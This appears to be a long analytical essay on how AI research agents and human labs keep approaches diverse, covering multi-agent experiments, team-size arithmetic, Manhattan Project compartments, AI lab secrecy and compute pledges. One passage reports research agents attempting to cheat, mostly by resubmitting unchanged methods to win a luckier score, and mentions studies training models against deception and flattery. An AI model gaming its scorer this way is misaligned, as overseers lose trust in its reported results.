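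Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main training data. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Over the whole campaign, they looked at 43 of the 447 available data sets and used 27. No agent ran a controlled test of that collection against another source, so they converged prematurely even if the choice was right.

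Communication probably explains little of it. In the first 15.8 hours the agents read each other's files only 37 times, and they exchanged no notes or trained models.

At hour 36, one agent noted that all the team's models depended on this collection, and it trained a new line of models on other data. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best was about 62. Blending the two made the main model worse at logic puzzles, so the agent dropped the new line. Another alternative, trained on shorter examples, also scored lower and was dropped after one round of experiments. These trials weren't very fair, since four agents had already worked on the main line for a day and a half.

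The team still did well, with a final model that averaged 67.3, about level with the 66.5 of the version released by the model's own developer. But the best score reached 60 within a day and rose only about seven points in the next three. In the last two days, no step leading to the final model added new training data. There was only one campaign and no comparison team that had to start from different data, so the effect of agreeing early on the final score is unknown.

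In August 2026, Anthropic described the same tendency in its study of multi-agent systems. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, agents with the same model, software and information act so alike that if one makes a decision, they all make it.

Ideas that agents produce separately are also narrow. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five models generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, each from five related papers. They represented each idea as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models made up only about a third of the difference.

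The largest shortfall (about 11%) came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the fact that the other four models were fairly small doesn't explain the result. The result still calls for caution because distance between texts is a rough measure of exploratory diversity, since two proposals can describe the same experiment in different words.

### When agents gain from sharing

Since copies have so much in common already, it might seem best to keep them apart. Most of the experiments point the other way.

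Park and colleagues, whose digit-recognition experiment is described in the section on delayed sharing, also tested agents on 25 puzzle games that come without instructions. Teams of five communicating agents solved 8.0% of the games on average. The best of five separate agents solved 2.2%, and it took 33 separate agents to reach 8.1%, using about five times as many tokens as the team. In one game, all 64 agents that played alone failed, but teams of five solved it in 65% of their attempts.

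In these games, clearing a level confirms that an agent's discovery works, so its teammates can safely copy it. On the computer tasks mentioned earlier, which lacked such a signal, sharing gave no advantage. The ratio of 33 to 5 also comes from a model that could hardly solve these games alone. Newer models solve them easily, so they would have less to gain from sharing.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compares versions of a system that normally has nine agents, varying how much the agents share. In the full system, agents see every result and comment on each other's proposals before anyone runs them. In one variant they see results but cannot comment, and in another they see none of each other's work. All versions have the same amount of computing for experiments.

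| Task | Full sharing | Results but no comments | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in heart cells | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting how cells communicate | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

Full sharing did best on all four tasks, by margins from slight to very large. More surprisingly, agents that could see everyone's results but couldn't comment (the middle column) did worse on both drug tasks than agents that saw nothing. Seeing the scores may have drawn them towards the leader when nobody could object, but with so few tasks, the result could also be luck.

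### Ten teams of ten

A laboratory with 100 agents can divide them into ten teams of ten, let the members of each team share everything, allow no contact between teams, and keep the best result. This is a middle option between one large team and 100 agents working alone. It resembles the semi-isolated subgroups in Fang, Lee and Schilling's model, but without any links between the groups.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 12 tasks, such as writing fast programs for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents were copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and worked for 12 hours on each task except one. Team members could post and read notes on a forum, but had no roles and no leader. An automatic scorer graded the solutions.

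The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The average gain falls to about 12% without the proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

Ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 on all four tasks that both attempted, by 8% to 30%. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. Scores fell on all four tasks when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100.

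Wang and colleagues blame copying. In a team of nine working on the pollution task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes after it appeared, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. If 100 agents are split into teams of ten and one team copies a dead-end solution, it occupies ten agents while the other 90 carry on, but in a single team of 100 it may occupy all of them.

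The evidence against big teams is weaker than the evidence against lone agents. Teams of 100 had only two runs on each task, except for one task with a single run. Their forum held thousands of posts, so its index listed only the newest 100 and any that an agent hadn't read. Some of the decline may have occurred because the forum was too crowded to use.

### The arithmetic of team size

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best score a laboratory can expect:

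*V* = mean + spread × √(2 ln(*B*/*k*))

*B* is the total number of agents and *k* is the number in each team, so there are *B*/*k* teams. The mean and the spread (the standard deviation) describe the scores of teams of size *k*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that teams are independent. The square root measures how far the best team should score above the average one.

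In one task, agents had to sort the items in a network into categories and could score up to 100. The table shows the formula's results for 100 agents.

| | 100 lone agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Spread | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| √(2 ln(*B*/*k*)) | 3.03 | 2.15 |
| Expected best score, *V* | 87.9 | 97.2 |
| Exact multiplier for a bell curve | 2.51 | 1.54 |
| Expected best score with that multiplier | 81.7 | 92.1 |
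| Measured best score | 81.5 | 95.1 |

The square root approximation overestimates the multiplier. With the exact multiplier, the predicted score for the lone agents is close to their measured score, but the prediction for the teams is three points too low.

The lone agents gain about 30 points from having many attempts, compared with 13 for the teams, but they start 27 points lower. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the spread (ln 1 is zero). It can win only if its mean is higher than the best of the ten smaller teams.

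Larger teams are easier to justify when more agents are available. If teams and lone agents have the same spread, teams of ten need a mean about 1.3 spreads higher than that of lone agents to be worth using when there are 20 agents in all, but only 0.73 spreads higher when there are 1,000. Ten is not a special team size. On the network task, twenty teams of five reached only 77.6, while two teams of 50 both scored a perfect 100.

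The formula predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did badly on tasks where many runs failed outright or scores clustered just below a ceiling.

The spread term assigns a value to differences between teams, but Wang and colleagues measured the spread among copies of one model. If every copy overlooks method B, the omission lowers all the scores together and doesn't show up in the spread, so running more teams won't reveal it. This is another case of correlated error, and correcting it requires a different model or different instructions.

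Better models may also gain less from repeated runs because their results vary less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored high on these tasks, but its scores varied little between runs, so repeating it added little. Teams of the small model that cost the same as five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored higher on four of eight tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of ten clearly outscored lone agents on only three of eight tasks.

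### Two kinds of manager

In the sixteen-box model, a coordinator who sent people to different boxes did slightly better than private search. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to the other nine and collected their reports. The managed teams did worse than both ordinary teams and lone agents on all three tasks they report. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5.

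This manager was a bottleneck. The workers couldn't hear from each other and had to wait for the manager before and after each task. So the experiment shows that one way of managing agents is bad, and a system with a different design had the opposite result.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an adviser reads a summary of all the results so far and assigns each worker a specific experiment. Workers can't see each other's work. They make several attempts at an assignment before the adviser steps in again, and they keep developing their own version even when it trails the best one. The adviser has no memory of its earlier reasoning and uses less than 0.6% of the tokens.

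Zhang and colleagues stopped the system partway through two tasks, then resumed from the same point with and without each feature, three times each. One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Letting workers see everything reduced further progress by 43% from one starting point and 17% from another. Removing the assignments reduced it by about 10% and 46%, respectively. Without assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature.

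A laboratory can withhold information or assign different work, and each helped here. A single full-length run without isolation ended at 1,336 cycles, against an average of 1,112 with it. But isolation may have helped by reducing distraction rather than by protecting diversity. Workers without it could read the project's complete history before every attempt, and Zhang and colleagues think the clutter distracted them. A laboratory might get some of the same benefit by giving agents a short summary of the other teams' work.

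### Does variety help?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. They sorted the agents' proposals into families and measured how evenly the proposals were spread across them. This spread stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during the runs, while scores kept rising.

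The agents converged heavily on similar methods. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own honest answers. Giving each of five agents a different starting idea supplied by human researchers didn't improve the results. Removing the shared forum cut the improvement on flattery from 23.3% of the possible gain to 17.1%, though in only one run.

Narrow search could still be harmful, because breadth and scores over the course of a run can't show what a much broader team would have found. Convergence was also less dangerous in these experiments because each took only about 30 minutes on one GPU, so agents could change course quickly. For two of the faults, they switched to another kind of method once it did better. When Chen and colleagues made agents reject proposals that weren't novel enough, test scores matched or beat the usual ones. In broader checks of the models'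 behavior, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

The best case for built-in variety comes from Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They assigned profiles from different disciplines to 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and asked them to improve a design for a language model's memory. All the agents could read each other's results. On a combined score where the original design counts as zero, the team reached 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team without the profiles. The team without profiles found its best design in round 22 of 80, while the team with profiles found its best in round 68.

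Each arrangement seems to have been run only once, so luck could explain part of the gap. The profiles also contained far more than a job title. The one on Bayesian filtering, for example, explained how to tell a stray error from a lasting change. This detail may be why the profiles helped, whereas Anthropic's study, according to Zhou and colleagues, found that prescribed roles made little difference to what agents produced.

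Using two different models does not guarantee variety if the agents share scores. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had Claude and Gemini agents share a leaderboard through 10,469 experiments on detecting car collisions in video. The top 100 experiments all used the same component to process the video. The agents had good reason to favor it, since its best result was 0.92 and the strongest alternative that Li lists reached 0.82. Li didn't run a team with only one of the models, so the study can't show whether mixing them helped.

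### Research without a reliable score

All these teams depended on a verifier, and even a good one makes the best result look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues report that when their agents retested 23 of their best models, 19 did worse on average than the first time, although the average drop across the 23 was small, at 0.4 points. Agents can also exploit luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of them agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score.

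Suppose the true quality of ten teams' results has a spread of 5 points, and the test adds random errors with the same spread. The top team will score about 10.9 points above the average, but only half of that lead will reflect true quality. If the scores were unrelated to quality, keeping the best of ten would be no better than picking a team at random. The spread term in the formula would then contribute nothing, and the laboratory should choose the team size with the highest mean. The mean itself would probably fall too, because team members need the scores to know whose work to copy.

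Running a scorer for 12 hours cannot answer many important research questions, such as whether a theory of how models generalize is right or whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vague or slow goals remain untested, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. The longest of these studies, Li's, took 27 days, but its agents could see the score of every finished experiment.

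A laboratory could get closer to answering such questions by giving agents an old scientific dispute that took years to settle, using a model trained only on text written before the answer was known. It could run some teams with full sharing and others without, and have them decide which experiments to fund. It could then check their decisions against the field's later history, although that history covers only the experiments that people ran.

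## Security compartments and independent teams

Many organizations already stop some staff from seeing other people's results, but they do it to prevent leaks rather than to keep approaches diverse. These security compartments usually won't also serve as independent teams, because each compartment normally holds one piece of a single plan, while an independent team attempts the whole problem.

| | Compartments | Independent teams |
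|---|---|---|
| What each group works on | One piece of a shared plan | The same problem as the other groups |
| Who knows the overall aim | Often only the leaders | Everyone |
| Why the groups are apart | One leak then exposes little | The groups can't copy each other |
| When anyone compares their results | Possibly never, since the pieces differ | On a date set in advance |
| What happens if one group fails | The whole plan may fail | Another group may still succeed |

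Suppose a system has four parts, and any group has a 70% chance of getting a given part right. If four compartmented groups build one part each, the chance that the whole system works is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If each group builds the whole system independently, the chance that at least one version works is 67%, but the groups do four times as much work.

A laboratory could instead assign two groups to each part. At least one of the two would succeed 91% of the time, so the laboratory would get all four parts working 69% of the time for twice the original work. This assumes that failures are unrelated, that a test can show which version works, and that the versions are interchangeable. Under those conditions, a secret project can gain a lot from having its compartments deliberately duplicate work.

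### Several ways to separate uranium

General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, wrote in a memoir that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security." He also thought it made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and only he knew about the entire project. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many workers learned from radio reports of the Hiroshima bombing what they had been making.

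The project's leaders nevertheless paid for several approaches to one of its hardest problems. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs, and in 1942 nobody knew how to separate enough of it. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley used magnets, Harold Urey's group at Columbia pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, and other researchers tried centrifuges. Arthur Compton's laboratory in Chicago was developing reactors to make plutonium, which could replace uranium-235. These groups had different heads and relied on different physics, so a single obstacle was unlikely to stop them all.

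Late in 1942, a committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis visited the main laboratories and favored gaseous diffusion, which used barriers. The project's leaders had already dropped the centrifuge, but they built huge plants for both gaseous diffusion and the magnetic method, at about $500 million each. The magnetic plant did the final enrichment of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. Secrecy made this spending easier because, according to Atomic Archive, it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics.

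So the variety came from leaders who could see all the methods and funded more than one. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls the committee that considered another separation method, which he was working on at Princeton. Its members each raised a different point, agreed on the best argument without anyone having to repeat it, and dropped the Princeton method.

Someone with a wide view could also combine methods. Outside the Army's project, Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed a simpler process called thermal diffusion. Reviewers had set it aside because it couldn't produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. In the spring of 1944, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, heard about Abelson's progress and suggested to Groves that the magnetic plant would produce more if it started with uranium that Abelson's process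 had slightly enriched. Groves had a thermal diffusion plant running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, within months. The reviewers had judged thermal diffusion as a rival to the other methods, and in a compartmented project few people knew enough about two methods to think of combining them.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Edward Condon, a physicist helping to run Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943 after a few weeks. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back," according to *Here's your damned organization chart*. Oppenheimer stayed and won an exception that let scientists at Los Alamos hold weekly colloquia and discuss each other's problems, although strict rules still separated the laboratory from the other sites.

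Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components of the project. This may help explain why Groves's general rules fitted a laboratory badly, since scientists need to invent new approaches and a person who watches a dial in a finished plant does not.

Los Alamos kept an unpopular approach alive without hiding results from the scientists who supported it. Most of the laboratory's scientists expected to set off a plutonium bomb by using a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. Seth Neddermeyer proposed implosion, which meant squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, and Oppenheimer let him lead a small group on it although many colleagues doubted it would work. In 1944, measurements of plutonium from reactors showed that a gun would be too slow, because the metal would blow itself apart before the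 pieces came together. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion that August, and it tested a plutonium bomb the following July. A small protected group and open discussion were enough to keep the approach alive in this case, but this is one success from a project with almost unlimited money.

Feynman told a story about the soldiers who ran punch-card machines to calculate how an implosion would behave. The Army had picked them for their technical ability but hadn't told them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three. They also worked nights without supervision and invented several of the programs the group used.

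Secrecy probably doesn't account for all of that ninefold difference. Feynman took over the group at about the same time, and it began running two or three sets of cards through the machines at once. Still, people are more likely to find a better way to do a calculation if they know what it is for.

The same talk includes a more alarming story about Oak Ridge. The Army hadn't told the plant's staff how a bomb worked, so they didn't know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction. Army officers thought the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. They didn't know that far less is needed when the uranium is in water, and nobody inside the plant could have caught the error because the Army had classified the physics. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, noticed the danger on a visit when workers wheeled a tank of uranium solution past. Feynman then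 inspected the storage rooms and explained the physics to the people in charge.

### Two weapons laboratories

In September 1952 the US government opened a rival weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller argued that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos set off the first full-scale hydrogen device only two months later, so competition from Livermore can't explain that success.

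Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, used an unusual uranium compound and fell far short of the expected yield. The first explosion left part of the test tower standing. If Livermore had been a department of Los Alamos, the Los Alamos leaders might have closed it after these tests, but it had its own management and political supporters.

In 1956, Teller told a Navy study that Livermore could make a powerful warhead light enough for a submarine's missiles, while Los Alamos's representative was more cautious. Competition between the laboratories may have encouraged Teller to promise more than a cautious designer would have. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol with Livermore warheads in 1960. But the warhead had a faulty safety device, and by 1966 officials thought about three-quarters of the warheads of one version wouldn't work.

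A single security boundary enclosed both laboratories, so scientists with clearances could read much of the other laboratory's work and review its designs. This access became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because scientists could no longer settle a disagreement about a weapon by detonating one. In 2015, a National Academies committee recommended new design competitions between the laboratories that would go as far as building prototypes.

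The government paid for two sets of designers, computers and test facilities, and each laboratory had a reason to lobby for new weapons. Nobody can say whether a single laboratory with two well-funded design groups would have done as well.

### Three satellite programs

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, began in September 1961, and the government kept its existence secret for 31 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Coldest Warriors* describes how the NRO's director, Joseph Charyk, divided the satellite work into Program A for the Air Force, Program B for the CIA and Program C for the Navy. The magazine calls some of the resulting competition "brilliantly constructive" and some "intensely destructive."

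The competition over how to get pictures back from orbit was constructive. Early satellites dropped film in capsules, so analysts could wait days or weeks for an image. By the early 1970s, Program A wanted to scan film in orbit and transmit the result, a smaller step from its existing satellites. The CIA's Program B proposed to send electronic images to the ground almost immediately, without using film. President Nixon chose Program B's more ambitious system in 1971, and the first satellite went up in December 1976. If Program A's proposal had been the only one, the government might have settled for the smaller step.

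The destructive part was largely a fight over control. CIA and Air Force officials spent much of the early 1960s arguing over who could design which satellites. The NRO had separate teams and a director to compare their work, but its early directors were also senior Air Force officials, so CIA managers had reason to doubt that a director would judge their designs fairly.

In 1992, a panel led by the aerospace executive Robert Fuhrman recommended replacing the three programs with divisions organized by function, such as imagery and signals interception. *NRO (National Reconnaissance Office)* describes reorganizations in 1989 and 1992 that centralized command under the director, while AFCEA, a defense and intelligence association, dates the major change to 1993. The new structure reduced duplication, but two programs would no longer routinely offer rival designs for the same decision.

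The NRO still had expensive failures after the merger. In 1999, it chose Boeing to build its next generation of imaging satellites, and in 2005 it cancelled the optical part after years of delays and billions of dollars in extra costs. The failure isn't simple evidence against the merger, because Boeing had beaten Lockheed Martin in a competition for the contract. But an organization learns much less from comparing two proposals on paper than from developing both far enough to find their faults.

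### Compartments at AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company had begun limiting knowledge of each "compute multiplier," an innovation that makes training more efficient, to people who needed it. Very few people knew all the multipliers, while more knew about one. Amodei said that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy.

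This system limits the damage from any one leak, but it can also hide pairs of changes that help only when used together, like those in the models of rugged landscapes. If different people know about each change, only someone with access to both is likely to suggest testing them together.

Under a practice OpenAI staff call "tenting," employees can see or discuss a project only if the company has cleared them for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The model o1 was one such project. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person said that "you either had everything or nothing" at first, but that the company later gave more people access to the specific things they needed. Both articles rely on the Financial Times, which interviewed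 unnamed people close to OpenAI, so they are effectively one source.

Much of the advice on AI security is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and preparing for insiders who might steal them. They defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2023, Amodei said a state that made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority would succeed.

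A laboratory can adopt these measures and still share research results with its own staff. A reviewer can test team B's model through a controlled interface without being able to copy its weights. A researcher on team A can learn that team B's method failed on long documents without getting the code. If the laboratory protects every result as strictly as the weights, it limits exchange between teams far more than it needs to.

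### A small team for code-breaking

A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows how security rules might reduce the number of teams. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

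The New York Times had reported days earlier that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause such research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The two sources said the NSA was also considering mandatory security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first.

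Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open inquiry, independent review and attempted attacks. She also argues that nobody can count on a mathematical discovery staying inside one country or a few laboratories.

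The companies' own discoveries support that last point, because if two American laboratories found weaknesses separately, a foreign laboratory may find them too. But this doesn't make it safe to publish the methods while people still depend on the weak systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

The restrictions could also remove people with different training. One of Reuters's sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work, and the other said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. A small team of Americans with similar backgrounds would be more likely to make correlated errors than the researchers now spread across several companies.

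The NSA could protect the findings and still have more than one team. It could clear a small group at each company, have each work without seeing the other's methods, and compare their results every two months. The NSA probably shouldn't be the only reviewer, because it also breaks foreign codes and might want some weaknesses left unrepaired. The secrecy could also have an end date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, and the government could review the restrictions then, though other organizations will take longer.

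### Conditions for double use

Compartments can serve as independent teams only if their problems overlap. If group A studies training data and group B studies chip design, neither tests an alternative to the other's work. A laboratory can limit the duplication to the one or two parts of the plan with the most uncertain outcomes and give each of those to two groups.

The groups also need separate heads and budgets. Livermore could survive two failed tests because the people running Los Alamos couldn't take its money. A manager who runs both groups can quietly steer one towards whatever works for the other, even if the groups never see each other's results.

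Isolated groups may still start from the same assumptions. The uranium teams avoided this because their methods relied on different physics, but four copies of an AI model with little contact chose the same main training data within an hour. An AI laboratory could forbid one group to use the favored data set, or give it a different base model. The restriction should last until the first comparison, because a group that can drop it after a bad week will probably return to the favored approach.

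Finally, somebody with clearance for every group has to compare results on dates set in advance. Unlike the NRO's early directors, that reviewer shouldn't control any group's budget or have a design in the competition. The reviewer should rank the approaches, look for ways to combine them, as Oppenheimer did with thermal diffusion, and warn every group about shared dangers. The Oak Ridge staff needed to know how much uranium they could safely store together, which they could have learned without being taught how to build a bomb.

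The reviewer can also catch unnoticed duplication. If four sealed groups each pick one of ten promising methods at random, there is about a 50% chance that at least two pick the same one, and the chance is higher if the groups have similar tastes. A second attempt at the same method can be useful, but the laboratory should choose it knowingly. Each group could give the reviewer a one-page plan before it starts. If two plans match, the reviewer could ask one group to change direction without saying who else is using the method.

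### What secrecy makes harder

Security rules make some of the arrangements in earlier sections easier to enforce. A researcher who agreed not to look at another team's results may still hear about them at lunch, but this is less likely if colleagues could lose their clearance for discussing them. The same rules can keep results from being shared before an agreed date. They can also improve private estimates, because judges from separate compartments have seen different data, so their errors are less likely to match.

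Other arrangements depend on wide access. A forecasting market needs enough informed traders, and its prices can reveal secret results to everyone who sees them. In a group of eight, a dissenter can hardly stay anonymous. A dissenter or an assigned critic may not have clearance to see the disputed results, and the panel that hears an appeal also needs clearance.

Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Suppose a design has a serious fault, and each person who reads it has a 5% chance of noticing. With a hundred readers, the chance that at least one notices is over 99%, but with eight it is only 34%. If the laboratory also clears three outside specialists who each have a 20% chance, the figure rises to 66%. Real readers often miss the same things, so the chance for a hundred colleagues with the same training would be lower than the calculated figure. The three specialists should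 therefore come from different fields, and at least one should have had no part in choosing the plan.

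## Whether a consolidated AI lab could keep these arrangements under pressure

Most of these arrangements take resources now and may bring benefits only later, so leaders in a hurry will be tempted to suspend them. Suppose a consolidated AI lab gives method A 90% of its compute and promises method B the other 10% for 26 weeks. If the director takes B's machines back on the first day, A's team can finish the same work 2.6 weeks early. If B keeps them, it has a one-in-five chance of a discovery that saves the lab 26 weeks. That is an average saving of 5.2 weeks, twice what the lab would gain by giving B's machines to A.

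The director should keep the promise, even though four times out of five the only result will be a late delivery. A director who breaks it delivers early, and nobody learns what B would have found. In most laboratories, the leaders who made the promise can also withdraw it.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." By May 2024, both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

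In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got anything close to 20%. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra machines between budgets. A later New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

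OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. It later told US senators that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company, not one particular team.

The wording made the pledge very hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or some other schedule. On the loosest reading, a company could provide 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the last. This team lasted less than a year, but a team getting 1% couldn't prove that the company had broken its promise until the fourth year.

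The team's access to compute also depended on the standing of one person, Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources told Kahn that the team's problems with compute then got worse, though another said the problems had existed from the start.

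After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. A company can reasonably make that choice, and March's account of exploration would predict the shift.

### Papers and departures

Leaders can also control which results the lab publishes. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Slashdot. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the 2017 Google research behind today's language models. The Financial Times report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai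 CEO* (2025). The Information reported that Meta added another internal review that year for papers from FAIR, its long-term research laboratory.

An embargo between companies could even preserve some diversity, since rivals can't copy what they haven't read. Blocking papers permanently is more worrying. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind refused to publish some comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Supporters of another approach need evidence that the favored one is weak, and outside researchers could have used these comparisons even if DeepMind's leaders had ignored them.

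Some researchers leave when their direction loses support. Leike wrote that OpenAI's Superalignment team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by that August, including co-founder John Schulman, though their reasons varied. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI laboratory and long argued that language models alone wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, left in late 2025 to start a company working on world models.

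Two resignations in 2026 attracted more attention but are weaker evidence about diversity, because both people objected to how their companies handled danger and neither is known to have left because a particular research approach lost its funding. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, Digital Market Reports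 wrote.

### Delays that companies accepted

AI companies sometimes accept a visible delay. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which is how well the model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks that summer after a hacking incident.

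Outside forecasters expect Anthropic's measures to gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much the measures would delay various milestones. They also modeled longer waits because Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

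| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

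Delaying pretraining gains so little because the rest of the company's research continues. During a waiting period, researchers can also keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is a little too low. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

These measures are meant for safety. They don't require Anthropic to test a second approach, and its staff could spend all six weeks improving the first. They do show that leaders in a close race can accept a delay this quarter for an uncertain benefit later. Investors didn't obviously mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Anthropic's leaders chose these delays themselves. If they had chosen to start training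 in November, nobody outside the company would have had a promise to hold them to.

### One laboratory or several

A merger would eliminate pressure from domestic rivals. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up much of a lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

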